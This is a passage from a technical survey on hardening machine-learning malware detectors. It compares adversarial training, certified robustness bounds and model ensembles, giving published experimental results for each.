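1. The inner step attacks the program. Its score is 1.5 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.5, so the model detects it. The simulated attacker adds C and D, the two calls with negative weights, and the score falls to −1.0.
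2. The outer step trains on the altered program with the label "malicious". In a linear model, this raises the constant and the weight of every function the program calls. Suppose each rises by 0.3.
3. The next round attacks the original program again, using the updated weights.

| Program | Score before the update | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Original malware (A, B) | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Attacked malware (A, B, C, D) | −1.0 | 0.5 |
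| A benign program (B, D) | −0.5 | 0.4 |

The model now detects the attacked malware, but it also flags a benign program that it used to pass. Benign samples in the same round lower the weights again, and training ends with weights somewhere in between. This defense naturally causes false positives because attacked malware resembles benign software.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues used a neural network, in which the effect of a call depends on the program's other calls. Their main search therefore uses the gradient of the loss. In each of 50 steps, it moves every feature by 0.02 in the direction that raises the loss, keeping all values between 0 and 1. It then rounds the values to 0 or 1 and restores any call the original program made. If the result has a higher loss than the original, it replaces the original in a batch of 16 programs. Training updates the network's weights once per batch.

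### How the search method affects robustness

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained separate networks with different inner searches and tested each network against all the searches. Two searches follow the procedure above, one rounding with a fixed cutoff and the other with a random cutoff for each feature. A third adds one call at a time. They also included an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's "benign" output instead of the loss. The table gives the share of malicious test programs that each network missed.

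| Trained on | No attack | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | One call at a time | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Fixed cutoff | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Random cutoff | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| One call at a time | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse and colleagues | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

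The network trained on the attack that searches one call at a time looked robust when tested against that same attack, missing only 7.9% of malware. It missed nearly all malware under the other three attacks. All four attacks make the same kind of change, so the difference comes entirely from how they search.

Random cutoffs gave the broadest protection, probably because they produced more varied samples. The researchers estimated that training with random cutoffs used about four times as many distinct malware vectors as ordinary training. Training on one call at a time used hardly more than ordinary training.

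The most robust network also had the most false positives, at 11.8% compared with 8.2% for ordinary training, so some of its improvement on unaltered malware may come from flagging more programs of every kind. Both rates are far too high for practical use, and the researchers did not adjust the thresholds to make them equal. They edited only feature vectors and did not build any altered programs.

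### Making realistic attacks affordable

For a model that reads raw bytes, the defender has to generate altered files. Lucas, Pai and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), studying both changes that keep a program working and changes that don't. Li and colleagues cite this work, and a 2024 follow-up on training such models "in hours, not months", as evidence that adversarial training helps against three kinds of byte-level change: editing bytes that never run, replacing instructions with equivalent ones, and moving blocks of instructions.

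Dynamic analysis makes the problem worse, because the defender also has to run every altered program. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) worked on a model from a commercial antivirus product. The model's input is a report of what a program did in a sandbox, including which files it opened, which registry keys (stored Windows settings) it changed and which commands it executed.

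The method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here the agent changes the report and is rewarded for evading the model. At each step it chooses what kind of change to make, which of the report's 13 categories to make it in, and what kind of text to insert. It can also target the entries that contributed most to the model's verdict.

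The allowed changes are based on what a malware author could do to a compiled program. The agent may add entries in any category and replace entries in any category except the list of system functions, where a replacement could break the program. It may not remove anything, since that would generally require rewriting the source code. When the agent renames a file, it must replace the old name everywhere in the report.

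Tsingenopoulos and colleagues changed reports instead of programs to save time. Each program runs in the sandbox for 150 seconds, and a full training session takes 15 rounds of 50,000 to 200,000 changes each, so running the altered programs would take 31,250 to 125,000 hours. They estimated an average of about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours when they edited the reports directly.

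This shortcut favors the defender, who needs only the report that a working program would produce, while an attacker needs the program itself. But an edited report may not match any real program. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues checked the changes by hand on a few programs, using a modified sandbox monitor to make the changes while the malware ran.

After each round of attacks, they retrained the model on a mixture of original and attacked reports. They then trained a new agent from scratch to attack the finished model. The table shows the results for separating malware from benign programs.

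| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| On gradient-based attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The budgets were large relative to the average report, which has about 1,000 entries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report the 1.6% above, although they also write that attack success on held-out reports always ended at zero. Training also changed which entries the model's verdicts depended on. Before training, file names made up a disproportionate share of these entries. Afterward, executed commands became more important, and registry keys and system functions remained important.

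The malware came from only three families, chosen because they show their malicious behavior without an internet connection. A model can make fewer kinds of mistakes on three families than on the hundreds found in real use. An accuracy of 99.1% could also include more false positives than would be acceptable in an antivirus product.

### Whether unrealistic attacks can stand in for real ones

Gradient-based training barely helped in that experiment, although it is the standard defense for image classifiers. The gradient points toward inputs that raise the loss, whether or not any program could produce them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues see their result as confirming *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023). That study found that training on realistic attacks can be much more effective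 in fields where many feature vectors match no real object.

Li and colleagues made a more detailed comparison using a Windows detector that is retrained monthly. The detector turns each program into an image and trains on older labeled files plus 500 recent ones. They trained some versions on images in which every pixel could change slightly, which are unlikely to match any working program. They trained others on real programs altered by a tool that routes function calls through added code. The table gives averages over five months and three false-positive rates.

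| Trained on | Success of large pixel changes | Success of altered programs | Detection of unaltered malware | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Large pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Altered programs, recent files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Altered programs, recent and older files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

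Neither kind of training gave real protection against the other kind of attack. The version trained on large pixel changes let through slightly fewer altered programs than the undefended one, but the difference is small compared with the variation between months. Its detection rate on unaltered malware was also 13 percentage points lower. Weakness against pixel changes matters less when defending against malware authors, because they can't edit pixels freely.

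That defender did best by altering only the recent files. This cut attack success by more than half with almost no loss of detection, and took half an hour longer per month than ordinary training. Detection fell severely only when Li and colleagues also altered the older malware, which reduced attack success by less than two more points.

Attacks used in training don't always have to produce a file. AutoRobust worked with edited reports, and PDF detectors trained on edited feature vectors resisted attacks on real files, as long as the conserved features stayed fixed during training. In both cases, the researchers limited the edits to changes that an attacker could plausibly make. Such edits take less work than attacks that produce real files, and seem able to replace them when they respect the same limits.

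### Attacking the model again after each retraining

A defender can attack the model once and add the evading samples to the training data, or do this in repeated rounds. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. In each round of the repeated version, the defender attacks the latest model and retrains it on the original data plus the evading samples from all earlier rounds. Jurečková and colleagues call this bilevel optimization because the attacker's problem is nested inside the defender's.

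The experiments used a separate random forest, trained on Ember features, for each of three malware families. An automated tool made the attacks by adding benign content and sections, editing header fields and substituting equivalent code. The table shows how often the altered malware evaded each model.

| Family | No attacked samples | One retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
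| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

Retraining once was nearly enough for Mokes but barely helped for DCRat. The attack on DCRat produced 155 new evading samples in each of three rounds before it stopped finding any. For Strab, the number fell from 128 to 25 in three rounds and then rose to 99, so a single round with few new evading samples is not a safe reason to stop training.

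Repeated rounds also increased the number of queries needed for the attacks that still succeeded. A successful attack on Strab took 31 queries on average against the original model and 3,118 against the final one. This increase would help a service that limits or monitors queries.

The small dataset makes these rates uncertain. Each family had 250 malicious and 250 benign samples in total, and the percentages fit test sets of about 50 malicious files, in which case 1.89% is one file out of 53. Finding no evasions among 50 files is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. Jurečková and colleagues also chose families on which the tool had been very successful, and tested with the same tool they had used in training. Their results are good evidence that repetition helps, but they don't show how well the models would work against a different attack.

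### A different search method and new changes

*REPLICANT* examined both of these problems in hardening experiments on seven Android detectors. Its attacker adds code fragments from benign apps and learns through reinforcement learning which one to add next. The paper compared training detectors against this attacker with training them against a greedy one, which always picks the fragment that seems to lower the detector's score most. Both attackers had full access to the model.

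Training took 15 rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a new attacker against the current detector and collected every evading sample it found, including those from early in its training. When each attacker trained for the same length of time, new evading samples became scarce after five rounds, so they doubled the attackers' training time every five rounds.

| Detectors trained on | Success of the learned attacker | Success of the greedy attacker |
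|---|---|---|
| Learned attacker | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attacker | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training the random forest on greedy attacks cut the greedy attacker's success rate to 7.8%, but the learned attacker still succeeded 77.4% of the time. Both attackers could use the same code fragments, so the difference comes from how they search among them. The greedy attacker keeps returning to a small number of fragments, and a detector can learn to discount those without becoming robust to the rest.

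The averages also combine detectors with different results. The ordinary linear model remained almost completely vulnerable after training on greedy attacks, but training on learned attacks reduced both attackers' success rates to about 10%. The same training worked less well for HCC, a neural network, against which the greedy attacker still succeeded 51.2% of the time.

Evasion of Sec-SVM, the linear model with bounded weights, fell to about 9% for both attackers. That is much lower than in the benchmark by Herzog and colleagues, where monthly retraining on altered apps left evasion at 86% to 90%. Repeated attacks on each new version of the model may explain much of the difference, but the tests also used different malware. *REPLICANT* attacked only apps that every detector in the comparison had caught, which are presumably easier to detect.

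In the first month after training, hardening lowered the detectors' mean F1 on unaltered apps from 0.804 to 0.748 with the learned attacker and to 0.773 with the greedy one. Sec-SVM dropped from 0.787 to 0.608, while the random forest lost less than 0.02. Averaged over three years without updates, the hardened detectors had a slightly higher F1 (0.295 compared with 0.267). Both values are poor, but the attacked samples may have prepared some of the detectors for later malware.

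The protection mostly disappeared when the attacker gained new code fragments. The researchers trained detectors using half the fragments, then gave the attackers the other half in stages. The learned attacker's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. Both halves consisted of code copied from benign apps, so the detectors had learned to recognize particular fragments more than the practice of adding them. A monotonic model would not have this weakness.

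### Settings for a training run

The defender first has to decide which changes the simulated attacker may make. Leaving out a feasible change creates a gap in protection, while including impossible ones can waste the model's capacity and reduce detection. For example, simulated attacks on a sandbox model need to change the program's behavior, and those on an Android model need to add all the features that come with a whole code fragment. The defender also has to allow more changes as attackers find new material.

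The second decision is how strong to make the attack. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, training on pixel changes four times as large cut the success of the large-change attack from 75.9% to 12.1%, but lowered detection of unaltered malware by nine points. Strength also includes the effort put into the search, which should increase as the model improves. Otherwise, the defender may think the model is robust when the search was just too weak to beat it.

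The mixture of attacked and unaltered samples matters too. Al-Dujaili and colleagues replaced the malware in each batch with attacked versions, whereas Jurečková and colleagues kept every original sample and added the attacked ones. Li and colleagues trained one version of their model with the older malware replaced, and its detection fell to 31.3%. They suggest that it learned from features that represented neither ordinary malware nor recent files.

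Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also saw accuracy on unaltered samples drop in some runs where the model had to tell malware families apart. They attribute the drop partly to the ratio of original to attacked samples, and to the network forgetting what it had learned earlier. Adjusting the ratio largely fixed the problem. No study establishes a best ratio for all models, so a sensible starting point is to keep the original malware in the training set and check detection on it after every round.

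Finally, the defender needs a retraining schedule, because ordinary updates can undo the hardening. *REPLICANT* updated detectors every month with 400 newly labeled apps. In one version, it also ran a round of attacks on the new malware and added the samples that evaded detection to the update. The table gives average F1 on unaltered apps and the success of a white-box attacker over three years.

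| Initial training | Monthly update | F1 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.267 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary | New apps | 0.498 | 98.2% |
| Hardened | None | 0.295 | 0.1% |
| Hardened | New apps | 0.479 | 19.4% |
| Hardened | New apps and attacked versions | 0.490 | 0.6% |

Adding attacked versions to the updates preserved nearly all the robustness, and F1 stayed close to that of the ordinary detector with the same labeling budget. But the absolute rates are optimistic, because the attackers in this test did not adapt to the updated detectors. The hardened detectors that let through 0.1% of attacks in this test had let through 9.9% in the main robustness test.

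### Checking whether the training worked

Testing a model on new attacked samples from the attacker used in training reveals little about its robustness. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that such samples follow the same patterns as those in training, even if the underlying malware is new. They therefore trained another agent against the finished model to look for remaining weaknesses.

They also prove that a model is robust to a set of changes with probability p exactly when the best possible agent succeeds with probability 1 − p. Finding that agent is difficult. If an ordinary agent fails, the model may be robust or the agent may have searched badly, so a failed attack doesn't certify robustness.

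Testing the model against a second search method is therefore useful. If attacks rarely succeed with the method used in training but succeed much more often with another that is allowed the same changes, the model has learned to recognize patterns specific to the first method. The defender can also withhold some feasible changes from training and use them only in testing. A large rise in evasion on those changes is a sign that protection will fade as attackers find new ones.

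False positives need to be measured separately, on benign files. If the defender recalibrates the hardened model to the old false-positive rate, any increase in false positives becomes a loss of detection instead. Of the five main experiments described here, only the one by Li and colleagues compared models at fixed false-positive rates, all 0.5% or higher. These experiments therefore don't show how much detection is lost to adversarial training at the lower rates that an automatic blocker needs.

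## Proving a bound on what an attacker can do

A failed attack leaves open whether a better one would have succeeded. A certificate settles that question for a stated set of changes, because it proves that none of them can alter the model's decision. If Δ(x) is the set of versions of a detected sample x that an attacker may produce, the certificate proves that:

f(x′) ≥ t, for every x′ in Δ(x)

Some certificates can be derived with simple arithmetic. Bounding a linear detector's weights certifies it against a limited number of additions, and a monotonic classifier is certified by design against additions of any size. Ordinary neural networks and decision trees are harder to certify.

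### Verified accuracy and accuracy under attack

A certificate guarantees only that changes in the stated set will not alter the verdict, which may still be wrong. A classifier that flags every file would have a perfect certificate and be useless, so the false-positive rate matters as much for certified classifiers as for any others.

Verified accuracy is the share of malicious test samples for which the defender can prove that the classifier flags every allowed version. Accuracy under attack is the share that the classifier still flags after one particular attack. The figure the defender really wants lies between them:

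verified accuracy ≤ accuracy against the best possible attack ≤ accuracy under one attack

An attack can miss a change that would have worked, and a verifier can fail to find a proof for a sample that is safe.

A classifier's detection rate under a tested attack can be far higher than its verified accuracy. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested an adversarially trained neural network with an attack that could insert content into one part of each document. The network still detected 84.6% of the malware, but its verified accuracy against the same insertions was 0%.

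When the researchers let the attack insert content anywhere in the document, detection rose from 84.6% to 94.7%, even though every change that had worked before was still allowed. The attack had probably searched badly, and the true detection rate for insertions anywhere can't be above 84.6%. For a network that they trained to be provably robust, the true rate for insertions into one part lies between 91.9% and 99.97%, a range of only about eight points.

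### PDF documents as trees

The paths that Hidost extracts from a PDF form a tree starting at the document's root. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, 42 different subtrees could appear directly under the root, such as those for the pages, the metadata and the action that runs when the file opens. Their detectors used 3,514 of Hidost's yes/no features, one for each path.

Subtree distance is the number of top-level subtrees in which two documents differ. Adding one page or a thousand changes only the pages subtree, so the distance is 1. Counting changed features instead would give very different distances for edits to a single subtree, because changing the metadata can alter at most 4 features, while changing the pages can alter up to 1,195.

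Yes/no features also keep the set of possible changes manageable. PDFRate counts pages, for example, and an attacker can raise that count as high as the number format allows. With Hidost's features, an attacker can do no more to the pages subtree than switch on any combination of its 1,195 features.

The researchers wanted to prove an insertion property and a deletion property. The insertion property means that malware stays detected whatever the attacker adds within a permitted number of subtrees, and the deletion property means the same for removals. Both cover some altered files that would no longer work as malware, because running every file in a sandbox to check would take too long. Including these files makes the properties harder to satisfy but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

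### Training on bounds

The pages subtree alone allows 2<sup>1,195</sup> combinations of features, so no search can try them all. Chen and colleagues instead let every feature the attacker may change vary from 0 to 1 and calculated the resulting range of outputs, layer by layer. If even the lowest score in that range is above the threshold, the sample has a certificate that none of these changes can evade detection.

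The calculated range can be wider than the real one. Suppose an attacker controls one feature, b, which ranges from 0 to 1, and two neurons output 3 − 2b and 2 − 2b. The score is the first output minus the second, which is always 1 because the 2b terms cancel. But if the outputs' ranges are calculated separately, they are 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, which gives a minimum score of 1 − 2 = −1. The method in the PDF study, symbolic interval analysis, gives tighter ranges by tracking such shared inputs.

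Training then minimizes the ordinary loss plus the worst loss that the ranges allow, weighted equally. Training on bounds tends to overestimate the worst loss, which can reduce accuracy but doesn't invalidate the proof. Adversarial training tends to underestimate it because its search may miss the best attack.

The table gives verified accuracy on about 3,400 malicious PDFs. "One" and "two" refer to the number of subtrees the attacker may change.

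| Model | False positives | Insert, one | Insert, anywhere | Delete, one | Delete, two | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% | under 1 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.15% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 87.5% | 7 min |
| Monotonic trees | 1.78% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 7.7% | 0% | 1 min |
| Bounds, one subtree | 0.56% | 91.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 84 min |
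| Bounds, one subtree and anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 84 min |

The ordinary network already resisted most deletions, so training on bounds helped mainly against insertions. It also raised the number of false positives from about 2 to about 15 of the 2,698 benign test files. Protection against insertions anywhere raised the number to about 51.

Monotonic trees had about as many false positives as the previous model and protected better against unlimited insertions. But they offered almost no protection against deletions, which are often easy for an attacker to make in a malicious PDF.

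### How much work attackers needed

Real attackers don't have to respect subtree distance, so Chen and colleagues also ran attacks without that limit. One was an improved version of EvadeML, which edits real PDFs. It eventually produced a version of every malicious file that evaded the ordinary network, changing at most 133 features. It also did this for the network trained on bounds for one subtree, but had to change up to 475 features. The attack took between three days and two weeks for each model it defeated.

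The researchers then adapted the attack to each defense. Against the monotonic trees, the attack moved the malicious content elsewhere in the document and deleted the original. Every file evaded the trees with at most ten changed features. Against the one-subtree network, the attack spread its edits over many subtrees, and even the easiest file needed 263 changed features to evade it.

The network that also had protection against insertions anywhere still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of attack. That figure is its accuracy under one attack, not a certificate, and the researchers say the attack's search had got stuck and needed improvement.

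The proofs don't apply to reverse mimicry, which starts from a benign document instead of a malicious one. The one-subtree network detected none of 250 such files. The network with the additional insertion property detected 50.8% and the monotonic trees 48.8%, a difference of five files.

### Properties that hold for every input

Verified accuracy is a statistic about test samples. Future malware may look different, and an attacker can look for a starting sample that has no certificate. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore train classifiers to satisfy properties for every possible input. Monotonicity is one such property, and they add four more:

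- **Stability:** replacing the value of one cheap feature with any other value shifts the score by at most a fixed amount.
- **High confidence:** if the model considers a sample at least 98% likely to be malicious, changes to cheap features can't make the verdict benign. In the two Twitter tests, the attacker could change only one such feature at a time.
- **Redundancy:** a confident detection survives unless the attacker changes cheap features in several groups at once.
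- **Small neighborhood:** small changes to all features at once shift the score only by a limited amount.

The model is a set of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. After each stage of training, a solver searches for two inputs that break a required property. One test used cryptojacking sites, which mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. These sites tend to run many background tasks, so more tasks should never lower the score. In one example from the paper, the solver finds that a site with three tasks scores lower than the same site with one. Training then adds a constraint against this, adjusts the rules and runs the solver again. The property holds for every input once the solver proves that no such pair exists.

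The defender has to decide which properties are worth enforcing. Chen and colleagues based some of theirs on 6,125 underground forum posts offering Twitter accounts for sale. Accounts with more followers cost more, so the researchers required that additional followers never raise an account's spam score. A spammer who wants to use follower count to evade the model has to buy a more expensive account.

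The effect on performance varied. Ordinary trees detected 87.0% of spam accounts at a false-positive rate of 2.3%, while the model with all five properties detected 81.6% at 2.4%. For cryptojacking, a model with four properties still detected every malicious site, but its false-positive rate was 3.2%, compared with 0.3% for ordinary trees.

In a test on spam links, enforcing the high-confidence property alone lowered detection from 99.0% to 97.6% and raised false positives from 1.5% to 5.4%. The resulting classifier still did better than trees of the same size trained without the features that attackers can easily change, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.986 compared with 0.961.

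A verified property can also be weak. The stability property for the Twitter models allowed the score to shift by 8. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, a sample that the model rates 98% likely to be malicious scores about 3.9, so a shift of 8 would reverse the verdict. The high-confidence property is more useful for such a sample, but it doesn't cover malware that the model detects with less confidence.

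Training took a median of 25 minutes for the cryptojacking model, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about a minute for ordinary trees. These models had 7, 15 and 25 features respectively. Ember has 2,568, which would make the solver's problem far larger.

### Trees trained with the cost of each change in mind

For an ensemble of decision trees, a solver can find the smallest change that gets a given sample past the model. This certifies that no smaller change to that sample will work. But the solver can take up to an hour per sample, which is too slow for training.

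In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead changed how training chooses each split in a tree. An expert first states how far an attacker can realistically raise and lower each feature. The training algorithm then scores each possible split as if the attacker had moved the samples near the dividing value to whichever side does the most damage.

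An example in the paper has six samples. The best ordinary split classifies all six correctly, but the attacker can push two of them across it, which reduces accuracy to 67%. A different split misclassifies one sample, but the attacker can't push any others across it, so accuracy is 83% with or without an attack.

The main test used links in Twitter spam. The researchers sorted changes to 25 features into four cost levels. For example, removing hashtags costs almost nothing, while spreading malicious pages over more servers requires renting from expensive hosts that tolerate abuse. They then used the solver to find the lowest total cost of evading each finished model.

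| Limits assumed in training | Accuracy | False positives | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Cost-based, smallest | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| Cost-based, medium | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-based, largest | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |
| Same for every feature, smallest | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Same for every feature, largest | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

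The paper's headline result is the 10.6-fold increase in the third row. The model in the second row looks like the better choice, with a 9.9-fold increase and half as many false positives. Training against a stronger assumed attacker didn't reliably help: the model with the largest cost-based limits did worse on every measure than the one with the smallest.

The increase also starts from a very low base. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and changing one of the lowest-cost features across its full range has a cost of 1. An average cost of 0.106 is therefore like moving one such feature by about a tenth of its range, which many spammers could presumably still do.

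### Voting over parts of a file

For a model that reads raw bytes, which has no short list of features to protect, a defender can instead limit how much any one part of the file contributes to the verdict. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, train a base model on chunks of consecutive bytes. To classify a program, they cut it into non-overlapping chunks of *z* bytes, classify each chunk separately and take the majority verdict. This general approach is called derandomized smoothing, and DRSM, which *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) cites, is another malware classifier based on it.

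The bound follows in four steps:

1. Suppose an attacker overwrites *p* consecutive bytes. They touch at most k = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra chunk is there because the overwritten part may begin in the middle of one.
2. In the worst case, all *k* chunks change from malicious to benign.
3. If n<sub>m</sub> chunks were malicious and n<sub>b</sub> benign, the new counts are n<sub>m</sub> − k and n<sub>b</sub> + k.
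4. Malicious verdicts stay in the majority if n<sub>m</sub> − k > n<sub>b</sub> + k, or n<sub>m</sub> − n<sub>b</sub> > 2k.

If 70 of 100 chunks are malicious, the difference is 40, so *k* can be at most 19, which would leave a count of 51 to 49. A patch of 18z bytes touches at most 19 chunks, so the verdict is certified against any patch of that size. Gibert and colleagues count a tie as malicious, which allows a twentieth changed chunk and a patch of 19z bytes. With 512-byte chunks, that would be 9,728 bytes in a program of about 51,000.

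The certificate is much weaker against scattered changes. It covers nearly 10,000 altered bytes in one place, but a two-byte patch can straddle a boundary and affect two chunks. Eleven such patches, 22 bytes in total, could therefore change 22 verdicts, which is more than the certificate allows.

### Appended and inserted content

Appending content creates new chunks and leaves the old ones unchanged. Each new chunk adds one benign verdict without removing a malicious one, so the difference shrinks by one instead of two. In the example, the attacker would need to add 40 full chunks to reach a tie at 70 to 70.

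Inserting content in the middle of a file is more dangerous. One extra byte near the start shifts all later bytes, so every later chunk has slightly different contents and might get a different verdict. Gibert and colleagues therefore first extend the program's headers and each of its sections to a multiple of the chunk size. Inserted content then occupies its own chunks and leaves the others unchanged.

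No certificate of this kind can cover an attacker who more than doubles the file's size. Even if every chunk in the file is malicious, the attacker can tie the vote by adding an equal number of benign chunks, and win it by adding one more.

The proof also applies to benign verdicts, which can hurt the defender. If 70 of 100 chunks in a legitimate program look benign, overwriting up to 18z bytes can't change the verdict, even if the new bytes are malicious code. Chunk voting is therefore poorly suited to finding a small implant in a large, otherwise legitimate program, unless the defender also inspects individual chunks. Gibert and colleagues suggest using each chunk's verdict to show an analyst which parts look malicious.

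Accuracy on unaltered programs depends on how much the base model can learn from a single chunk. Larger chunks give it more context, but there are fewer of them, and each can hold more of the attacker's content. Running the defense takes a moderate amount of computation because the base model processes each byte only once. An earlier defense by members of the same group replaced random bytes with a placeholder and classified many full-length copies of each file, which took more computation.

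### Random deletion

*RS-Del* (2023) certifies robustness in terms of edit distance, the number of single bytes an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. It makes many copies of a file, deletes bytes at random from each copy, classifies what is left and takes the majority verdict. The edits can be anywhere in the file, so this approach handles scattered and shifted bytes better than chunk voting.

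The proof relies on the chance that the deletions remove everything the attacker added. Suppose the defense deletes each byte with probability *q*, and the attacker inserts *r* bytes. The deletions remove all *r* bytes from a share q<sup>r</sup> of the copies, which are then like copies of the original file. If the model flags every copy of the original, it flags at least that share of the new copies. The verdict is guaranteed to stay malicious if q<sup>r</sup> is more than half.

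With *q* = 0.995, the limit is 138 bytes. To cover 10,000 inserted bytes, *q* would have to be about 0.99993, and the model would have to classify a program of a million bytes from roughly 69 of them, so certificates from random deletion are small. According to Gibert and colleagues, *RS-Del* classified 91% of samples correctly, with a certificate for edits of up to 128 bytes.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. The defender cannot classify every possible copy and instead estimates the share of malicious verdicts from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling more copies reduces that chance but increases the running time.

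*Towards Certified Malware Detection* applies random smoothing to a detector's features instead of to raw bytes, and compares the smoothed model with the original on clean and artificially noisy inputs. This comparison measures how well the model tolerates noise, but not how well it resists an attacker who chooses the changes.

### How certified sizes compare with real changes

Gibert and colleagues estimate that published attacks on byte-level models usually change thousands of bytes, so a certificate for 128 bytes covers only a small part of what attackers already do. Some of the attacks in *EXE-Bench* added megabytes. Chen and colleagues cite a real example from work on PDF malware, in which lengthening a file to about 7 million bytes was enough to evade Gmail's scanner.

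Chunk voting can cover thousands of bytes in one place, but its limit depends on the size of the malware. A 5-megabyte program with mostly malicious chunks could have a certificate against a megabyte of added content, but a 50-kilobyte program can't have one against even 51 kilobytes, rounding aside. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can choose a small program and pad it heavily.

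A model with a certificate can also resist attacks less well in practice than one without. In *EXE-Bench*, every version of BBDnn with a certificate resisted attacks less well than the ordinary version. A certificate guarantees a minimum level of robustness, which may be lower than what another model achieves without one. Gibert and colleagues, however, report that chunk voting resisted strong insertion attacks better than defenses based on random noise.

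Packing a whole program defeats all these byte-level bounds, because it changes almost every original byte. In the example with 100 chunks, the certificate would have to allow for changes to all 100 instead of 20. An edit-distance certificate would have to cover nearly as many edits as the file has bytes.

A better proof wouldn't remove this limit. After strong encryption, a malicious program and a legitimate one of the same size both look like an unpacking routine followed by random bytes. A static classifier that provably flagged every encrypted version of a malicious program would also flag legitimate programs packed with the same tool.

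## Combining, layering and randomizing models

A defender can combine several models by having them vote on each file. A layered system runs fast checks first and sends only the undecided files to slower ones. A moving-target defense picks one of several models at random for each file, or replaces its models from time to time, so that attackers have no fixed target to study. All of these designs work best when the models make different mistakes.

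### Transfer between models

Transfer occurs when a sample that an attacker altered to fool one model also fools another. It is common because models trained on similar data learn similar rules. If a string is frequent in benign apps and rare in malware, a linear model, a random forest and a neural network will probably all treat it as a sign of a benign app, so adding it to a malicious app lowers all three malware scores.

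Suppose five models each miss 30% of altered malware. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same sample 0.3<sup>5</sup> = 0.24% of the time, and at least three miss it 16% of the time. If the same samples fool all five models, both figures are 30% and the extra models add nothing. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples*, note that adding models to an ensemble significantly reduces its error if the models are accurate and independent.

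Independence is hard to achieve under attack. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) simulated an attacker who saw only a defense's verdicts and trained four kinds of substitute model on them. The attacker kept only altered samples that fooled at least three of the substitutes. Against the most vulnerable defenses, about 96% of these samples evaded detection on two Android datasets, and 42% did so on a Windows dataset where the attacker could only add features. These figures exclude samples that failed against the substitutes, so the share of all malware that evaded detection was lower.

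Before combining models, a defender can measure how often attacks transfer between them by attacking each one separately and counting how many of the samples that evade it also evade the others.

### What each voting rule costs

The table assumes five models, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors. The daily figures are for the invented service that checks 999,000 benign files a day.

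| Rule for flagging a file | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Models an attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.1% | 999 | 1 |
| Any of the five flags it | 0.5% | 4,985 | 5 |
| At least two flag it | 0.001% | 10 | 4 |
| A majority flags it | 0.000001% | 0.01 | 3 |

Real models share some of their errors, for example on unusual installers. If all five flag the same benign files, every rule has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so majority voting doesn't reduce false positives. The rate for the any-flag rule can't exceed 0.5%, however the errors are related. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the defender would have to run each model at a false-positive rate of 0.02%, which lowers its detection rate.

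With five models, majority voting lets an attacker ignore the two most robust and concentrate on the other three. Averaging the models' scores lets one very low score outweigh several moderately high ones. Averaging linear models also leaves the attacker only one set of weights to work against.

The any-flag rule, also called veto voting, can produce far more false positives than the table suggests. Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, measured false-positive rates of up to 25% on Drebin's data. In their later evaluation, veto voting was among the hardest defenses to evade, but its false-positive rate was again high. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from flagging too many files of every kind.

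### Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

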